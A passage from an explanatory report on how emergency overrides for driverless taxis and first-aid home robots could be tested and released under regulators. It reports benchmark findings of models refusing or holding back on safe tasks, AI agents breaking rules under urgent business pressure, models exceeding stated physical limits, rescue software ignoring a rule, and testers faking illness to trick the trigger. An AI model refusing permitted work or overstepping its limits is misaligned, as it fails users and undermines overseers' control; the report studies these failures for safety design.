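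A home robot's record would be more intrusive than a taxi's because it would show the inside of someone's home. The robot could store only what it recorded in the minutes around the emergency and send that to the regulator without the person's name.

A robot told to stay out of the bathroom needs a gentler rule for going in. If the resident has been inside for an unusually long time, the robot could knock and speak, then call a relative or carer, and enter only if the resident still didn't answer. The resident could choose the waiting time when setting up the robot.

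### Will exceptions spread?

Once a taxi has a higher speed setting, people will suggest other uses for the setting. A hospital might want it for urgent blood deliveries, or a company for passengers who pay more. Some extensions could be reasonable, such as Parliament's 2015 widening of Britain's speed exemption to cover more medical responders. But each one adds speeding trips, and people on the road would find it harder to predict what a taxi will do.

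The mathematics of rulebooks supports part of this objection. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is sure to preserve the existing order of outcomes only if it ranks below every other rule. An emergency exception at the bottom could never override the speed limit, so it has to rank higher, where it may change decisions its writers didn't consider. Engineers would have to recheck the whole rulebook after adding it.

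Regulators could slow the spread of these exceptions by giving each one an expiry date and requiring a new safety case for every added use. They could also publish how often companies use each exception and how many activations are false. Keeping the higher cap in a separate monitor would prevent a company from extending the exception through an ordinary update to its driving software. A legislature under pressure could still widen an exception, but it would have to do so openly.

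### Cases that no list foresees

Ramanayake and colleagues are right that designers can't anticipate every situation that would justify an exception. Some patients will die because their emergency doesn't meet the written conditions, though a machine with good judgement might have saved them.

The alternatives have this problem too. People choose the factors in a goal function, and a factor they leave out won't affect the score, even if an emergency depends on it. The rule-bending robot looks for similar cases in its memory, but the closest one may still be too different. Evans and colleagues argue that machines don't understand what their data mean in the real world, so an unfamiliar emergency is a poor time to give a machine more discretion.

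A planned exception also doesn't have to name every illness. The taxi rule could cover any condition where the dispatcher judges that a few minutes' delay could kill or permanently disable the passenger. A severe allergic reaction would qualify even if the rule's writers hadn't thought of it. The dispatcher could decide whether a condition qualifies but couldn't change the maximum speed or the taxi's ODD.

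Regulators can also use unforeseen cases to improve the rule. Ramanayake and colleagues suggest that if software repeatedly tries to override a rule, the rule itself may be incomplete. Companies could similarly record every request that a dispatcher refuses because the rule doesn't allow it, along with what happened to the passenger. If several passengers with the same medical condition die after such refusals, the regulator would have evidence for adding that condition to the rule.

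## How could an emergency override be tested?

Before approving an override like the taxi rule, a regulator would need evidence for four claims: the override starts when someone needs it, it stays off otherwise, the machine is safe at the higher limit, and the machine returns to the ordinary limit afterwards. Engineers already have good methods for testing much of the machine's behavior at the higher limit and during the return. It is harder to show that the override starts at the right times, because real emergencies are rare and staged ones don't reproduce them well.

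### Building the safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other products that work without human supervision, calls for a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that each safety case covers a particular application in a specified environment. A good safety case for a taxi driving at 50 km/h therefore doesn't cover driving at 65 km/h on the same street. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard gives criteria for judging a safety case but doesn't prescribe its form, so a company could use the four claims as its main headings.

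| Claim | Main evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It starts when it should | Test scenarios, records of real emergencies | Patients whom the software, the remote assistant or the dispatcher missed |
| It stays off otherwise | Ordinary rides, attempts to trick it | More false activations than the agreed rate |
| The machine is safe at the higher limit | Simulation, track and road tests, force measurements | Crashes, near misses or injuries beyond the estimate |
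| It returns to normal | Faults that testers cause on purpose | A higher limit that outlasts its conditions |

Improving one result can worsen another. A more sensitive trigger detects more real emergencies but causes more false activations, and an override that ends at the slightest fault will sometimes end with a real patient aboard. The company therefore has to prove all four claims with the same software and settings.

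The new international rules for driverless vehicles already require similar evidence. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must show that their virtual test tools are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The version for countries that use type approval still needs their consent. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

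### Testing the trigger on emergencies

In scenario testing, engineers describe an emergency, list the details that could vary, and run the software on many combinations of them. If the emergency is a passenger collapsing in a taxi, the details might include the passenger's posture and clothing, the light, and whether anyone else is in the car.

Generated video can supply many of these scenes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build a safety test for robots, because dangerous events are rarely recorded and are unsafe or impractical to stage. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) also uses a video model to test robot software, including in situations unlike those the software was trained on. But a video model may not have learned accurately what a stroke looks like, so engineers should first check that the robot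 software does about as well on real recordings as on generated versions of the same events.

The scenarios should also cover the written conditions. *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests how language models apply professional rules, has useful categories: cases that clearly meet an exception's conditions, cases with too little evidence, and cases on the boundary. The models failed to apply a valid exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and wrongly applied one in 1.3%. For the taxi rule, a clear case might be a passenger with signs of a stroke and no ambulance for 20 minutes. In a case with too little evidence, the dispatcher might not have answered yet. In a boundary case, the override might save 1 minute 55 seconds when the rule requires two minutes.

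Detectors tend to perform better in staged emergencies than in real ones, as researchers found when they tested fall detectors on real falls. An actor slumps the way the designers imagined, at a time the testers chose. The actor also has a pulse and breathes normally, so a working chest sensor should detect nothing wrong. Engineers can partly avoid these problems by testing each sensor separately on recordings of real patients, with their consent. They would still need actors to test how people respond, for example by timing how long a remote assistant takes to look at the passenger and reach a dispatcher.

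### How many rides without a false activation?

If a company sees no false activations in n rides, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This assumes that rides are independent and that each has the same probability p of a false activation. The probability of seeing none in n rides is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication, as long as n is more than 30.

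To show that false activations happen on fewer than one in a million rides, the company would need three million rides without one. At the 450,000 trips a week that Waymo reported in January 2026, that would take just under seven weeks. Each false activation would increase the number of rides needed.

| False activations seen | Rides needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
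| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million |

A system has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. If its true rate of false activations were exactly one in a million rides, it would have only a 5% chance of completing three million rides without one. For a 90% chance, the true rate would have to be about one in 28 million.

Small tests prove very little about rare errors. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) tested whether robots would carry out dangerous household instructions, with 15 trials per condition. Even 0 errors in 15 trials is consistent with a true error rate of up to 20%.

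The same arithmetic applies to missed emergencies. To show that the trigger misses fewer than 5% of them, a company would need it to catch about 60 real emergencies in a row. If 1 ride in 100,000 involves an emergency, as in the earlier example, it would take about six million rides to encounter that many.

Testing each check separately may be quicker, but multiplying the results could understate how often both fail on the same case. If the software and the remote assistant each made no mistakes on 300 harmless cases, the 3/n rule gives each an upper bound of 1%, and multiplying gives 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises this use of the rule because the caution built into each bound compounds, which makes the combined figure too high. For an override, the greater danger is that the figure is too low, because the true rate could be far higher if the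 assistant tends to be fooled by the same scenes as the software.

Rides aren't fully independent either, since one blackout could set off hundreds of alarms and the same commuter may fall asleep in a taxi every Friday. Three million rides in a dry, sunny city also provide little evidence of how the trigger performs when passengers wear winter coats or cameras fog up. And if the company changes the trigger's software, it has to either show that the earlier rides still count or start the test again.

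### Running the trigger silently

A company can gather these rides without speeding. It installs the trigger in its ordinary taxis and sets it to log when it would have requested the override, without letting it change the taxi's speed limit. Reviewers then check the recording of each request, along with any ambulance or hospital records they can lawfully obtain.

Only the override should be silent, so if the trigger detects what looks like a stroke, the remote assistant must still check the passenger and call for help. To find emergencies the trigger missed, reviewers also need to compare its records with emergency calls from the cars and check a random sample of other rides.

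To test the whole process, the company could ask the assistant and dispatcher whether they would have approved the higher speed. They may answer less carefully than they would in actual use, since a wrong answer has no consequences. So if the company counts only requests that a person approved, it should also report the total number the software made.

Silent trials miss people who try to cheat, because passengers have no reason to fake an illness if the taxi can't speed. Testers would have to play those passengers by pleading, claiming to be doctors and insisting that there is no time to check, particularly if a language model handles any part of the conversation. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study of AI agents doing office work, urgent business needs led every model tested to break rules.

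The checks need to continue after approval. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case still holds. The paper's reasons for monitoring include frequent software updates and unforeseen changes in the environment. One indicator for an override could be the number of false activations per million rides, with a set level at which the company must switch the override off.

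### Testing at the higher speed

GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a method developed in China for testing whether automated vehicles follow traffic rules. It covers 12 driving tasks and 398 criteria, and combines simulation with tests at closed sites and on public roads. A test like this would normally fail a taxi for driving at 65 km/h where the limit is 50. Testers would need a second version that fails the taxi only if it exceeds 65 km/h or speeds without approval.

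The company could collect data at 65 km/h on roads where that speed is legal. This would show how well the sensors and brakes work, but not how pedestrians on a 50 km/h street react to a faster car. For that, testers need a closed track and dummies that step out as late as real people do.

Suppose a dummy steps out 20 metres ahead and the taxi brakes immediately at 6 m/s². At 50 km/h, the taxi stops after about 16 metres, but at 65 km/h it hits the dummy at about 33 km/h. So the higher speed is acceptable only if the taxi notices people earlier or slows down wherever they could step out unseen, and the track test should check both.

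No trial could measure the extra deaths directly because they are too rare, at roughly three to five per million trips by the earlier estimate. A company would need 600,000 emergency trips without a death to show that the rate is below five per million. It has to rely instead on near misses and hard braking, which are common enough to count, and on the distance the taxi keeps from people.

### How reliable must the monitor be?

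The separate monitor that holds the taxi to 65 km/h is a safety function, and engineers prove its reliability differently. ISO's 2025 standard for industrial robots has clauses on safety function performance, fault detection, parameter setting and speed limit monitoring. ISO 13849-1, the usual standard for safety-related machine controls, grades safety functions from level a to level e. At level d, which is common for robots, a dangerous failure should happen less than once in a million hours of operation.

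Engineers calculate this failure rate from data on the parts, the number of independent channels and the share of faults that the system detects by itself, rather than by running a robot for a million hours. The calculation works for a circuit that compares a measured speed with a stored number, but not for software that interprets video, because the software can misread a scene while every part is working. This is why testing the trigger takes millions of rides and testing the monitor mostly doesn't.

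A monitor with an override can fail in two ways that an ordinary monitor can't. It can switch to the higher limit without approval or stay there too long, and the calculation has to include both. A robot giving chest compressions also can't treat stopping as automatically safe, the way most safety functions do.

### Measuring a push that is meant to be hard

Engineers check contact limits by letting the robot hit an instrument that imitates part of the body. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021), a protocol from an EU-funded project, is for factory robots that could trap a worker against something. The instrument has a plate on a spring, with a soft pad on top, and testers choose the spring and pad to match the body region. A load cell measures force, and a thin foil measures pressure.

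The testers run the robot's real program and switch off any protective feature that isn't safety-rated. They repeat each collision three times. The robot fails if the highest reading exceeds the limit for the body region being tested. ISO's *Test methods for measuring forces and pressures in human-robot contacts* (2023) covers measurements like these for professional robots in industry and services. It excludes consumer and medical robots, but allows its methods to be used for them where appropriate.

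This kind of test can't show that a robot gives good chest compressions, because it sets only a maximum, and a robot that never touched the patient would pass. COVR's protocol also counts the first half-second after contact as a brief blow and everything later as clamping. If a robot gave 110 compressions a minute without lifting its pad from the chest, the first push would count as a blow and the identical pushes after it as clamping.

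A test of chest compressions should mainly measure depth. The robot should reach 5 to 6 cm on artificial chests ranging from very soft to very stiff, including some that soften during the test, as real chests do. Testers would also measure the rate, the position of the pad, the length of any pauses and whether the chest rises fully between pushes. They would record force mainly to check the backup cap on force. The test should last as long as an ambulance might take to arrive. Testers should run it on carpet as well as hard floors, with only the robot's own weight holding it down.

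A manufacturer would eventually need evidence from patients. Good results on a mannequin wouldn't be enough, as the second Seoul machine's weaker results in pigs showed.

COVR requires a separate test for every safety configuration that a robot's program uses, so the first-aid setting would need its own tests. These should include accidental contact, because if a relative leans over the patient while the force cap is raised, the arm could hit the relative with far more force than the ordinary setting allows. Although COVR suggests that a person losing consciousness is typically not foreseeable misuse of a factory robot, an unconscious person is the main case for a first-aid robot.

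### Returning to normal

Under the taxi rule, any of six events, such as a lost connection or a failed warning light, ends the override. Testers can cause each event on a track and measure how soon the lower limit takes effect. They should also test all 15 pairs of events, because one electrical fault could easily disable a sensor and the connection together.

Some tests should trigger a fault that ends the override in traffic or on a bend, because a taxi that slows abruptly with another car close behind creates a new danger. Testers should also restart the taxi's computer during a trip and confirm that the ordinary limit applies again.

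Testers could have a paramedic push a home robot's arm aside, make a mannequin start to breathe, or cut the main power while the robot leans over the mannequin. The robot should move clear without falling, and the ordinary force cap should apply the next time it bumps into somebody.

### What current robot benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks test whether AI models understand physical danger, and the best known are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series. The first, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), included questions based on hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.6% on these questions when told to follow Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and 94.7% with the best set of rules the researchers tried.

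*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images. The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in about 92% of the written scenarios, but did worse at judging whether an action would make things safer. For the videos, models had to find the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos.

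In the image tests, models received limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and had to point to suitable objects. They broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models have probably improved, but errors this frequent are a good reason to keep a robot's limits in a separate monitor.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind added a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's new model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes only once the area is clear. This rule is sensible in a warehouse, but it would prevent a robot from ever touching a patient.

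Cui and colleagues' benchmark has 1,632 tasks and gives models six possible responses: proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure, or hand over to a human. An answer is fully correct only if it picks the right response, identifies the risk and proposes a workable action. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. Its errors were mostly cautious. On single images, it wrongly held back in 49.2% of the tasks that were safe and went ahead in only 4.6% of those that needed a safeguard or a refusal.

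Safety training can make this worse. After Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 examples, it no longer went ahead in any sequence that needed an intervention. But it also held back in 71.9% of safe sequences, up from 10.5%. A robot using such a model might hesitate in an emergency even when a planned exception plainly applied.

As their makers describe them, none of these benchmarks rewards a model for exceeding a limit to save someone, and other tests have the same gap. In the example in *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor asks a robot to lift more than its rated capacity, and the constructive response is to fetch a dolly. In one *DriveCombo* (2026) question, an ambulance approaches a car, and the right answer is to pull over. In the experiments in *LEASH* (2026), a robot's planning software can ask for permission, which the testers always give, but this doesn't override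 the safety checks. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) does recognise that refusing too much harms patient care, and measures how often models do it.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes a simulation that ran rescue software on 1,000 random maps with five victims and several hazard zones that a rule told it to avoid. When crossing a zone took no extra time, software that ignored the rule completed all its assigned rescues, while software that obeyed it completed 81.1%. When each step into a zone took six times as long, the software that ignored the rule completed only 72.6%, compared with 81.3% for the software that obeyed. But the zones never injured anyone, so the simulation leaves out the harm that such a limit would normally be meant to prevent.

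A useful benchmark would show the model the same emergency several times, changing only whether an approved exception applied. The model should use the higher limit when the approval is valid, and otherwise stay within the ordinary limit and get help in other ways, even when the patient will probably die. Researchers would also have to run part of the test on real robots, because a model's refusals in text don't carry over to controlling a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found this with tasks such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner.

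### Drills with emergency services

Drills test what software tests leave out, mainly how people respond to an override. A taxi with an approved override might reach a hospital where nobody expects it, stop at the wrong entrance, or meet a police officer who tries to pull it over. A drill with an actor as the patient would reveal such problems without the taxi exceeding the speed limit. Testers could time how long the dispatcher took to approve the trip and how soon hospital staff opened the doors, and check whether anyone knew how to cancel the override.

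Some drills should come without warning, because people who expect a call answer it faster. Others should simulate a blackout in which dozens of cars request help at once. The United States may soon offer relevant guidance. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, is updating its voluntary advice on automated driving and has suggested a chapter on interactions with emergency responders, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *US Activity on Update to the Automated Driving System Guidance* (2026). The public can comment until July 2027.

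### Releasing it in stages

After the silent trial, a regulator could let the company release the override in steps.

1. The dispatcher can send a taxi to hospital under the full procedure, but only at the legal speed.
2. The taxi may drive at up to 55 km/h, on a few roads, in dry weather and daylight.
3. The cap rises to 65 km/h on the same roads.
4. The regulator adds other roads, then darkness, then rain.

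The step at the legal speed could be the most informative. It gives patients much of the benefit without the added crash risk, and it shows how often a higher speed would have saved two minutes. If a higher speed would almost never have done so, the company could stop at this step.

People should review every activation, because there will be few. Suppose 1 ride in 100,000 involves an emergency, the checks catch 90% of these, and one in ten of those meets all the conditions. A company with 450,000 rides a week would then have about 20 activations a year. If at least 14 of the first 20 were real emergencies, the regulator could be 95% confident that more than 46% of activations are real, which is the threshold for stroke patients under the most pessimistic crash figures. But 20 trips without a crash would only rule out crash rates above about one in seven trips, so almost all the evidence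 that the speed is safe must come from earlier tests.

The reviewers should include a doctor and someone independent of the company. For each trip, they would ask whether the emergency was real, whether every condition was met, how much time the higher speed saved and who else it endangered. The UN rules already require vehicles to store safety-relevant data. The monitoring framework in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* could add a record of which exception permitted the speed. The override should be suspended after any injury, or any activation without a dispatcher's approval, until the reviewers have explained what happened.

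A home robot could begin in a care home, where a nurse can take over at once. It might then work in private homes with a dispatcher's approval, and only much later without a connection to one. In its silent trial, the robot would have to stop before giving chest compressions, but it could speak to people who seemed to have collapsed and shake them by the shoulder, since checking a sleeping person does little harm. If 10,000 robots ran for three years without wrongly deciding to start compressions, the true rate of such errors would probably be below one in 10,000 years of use.
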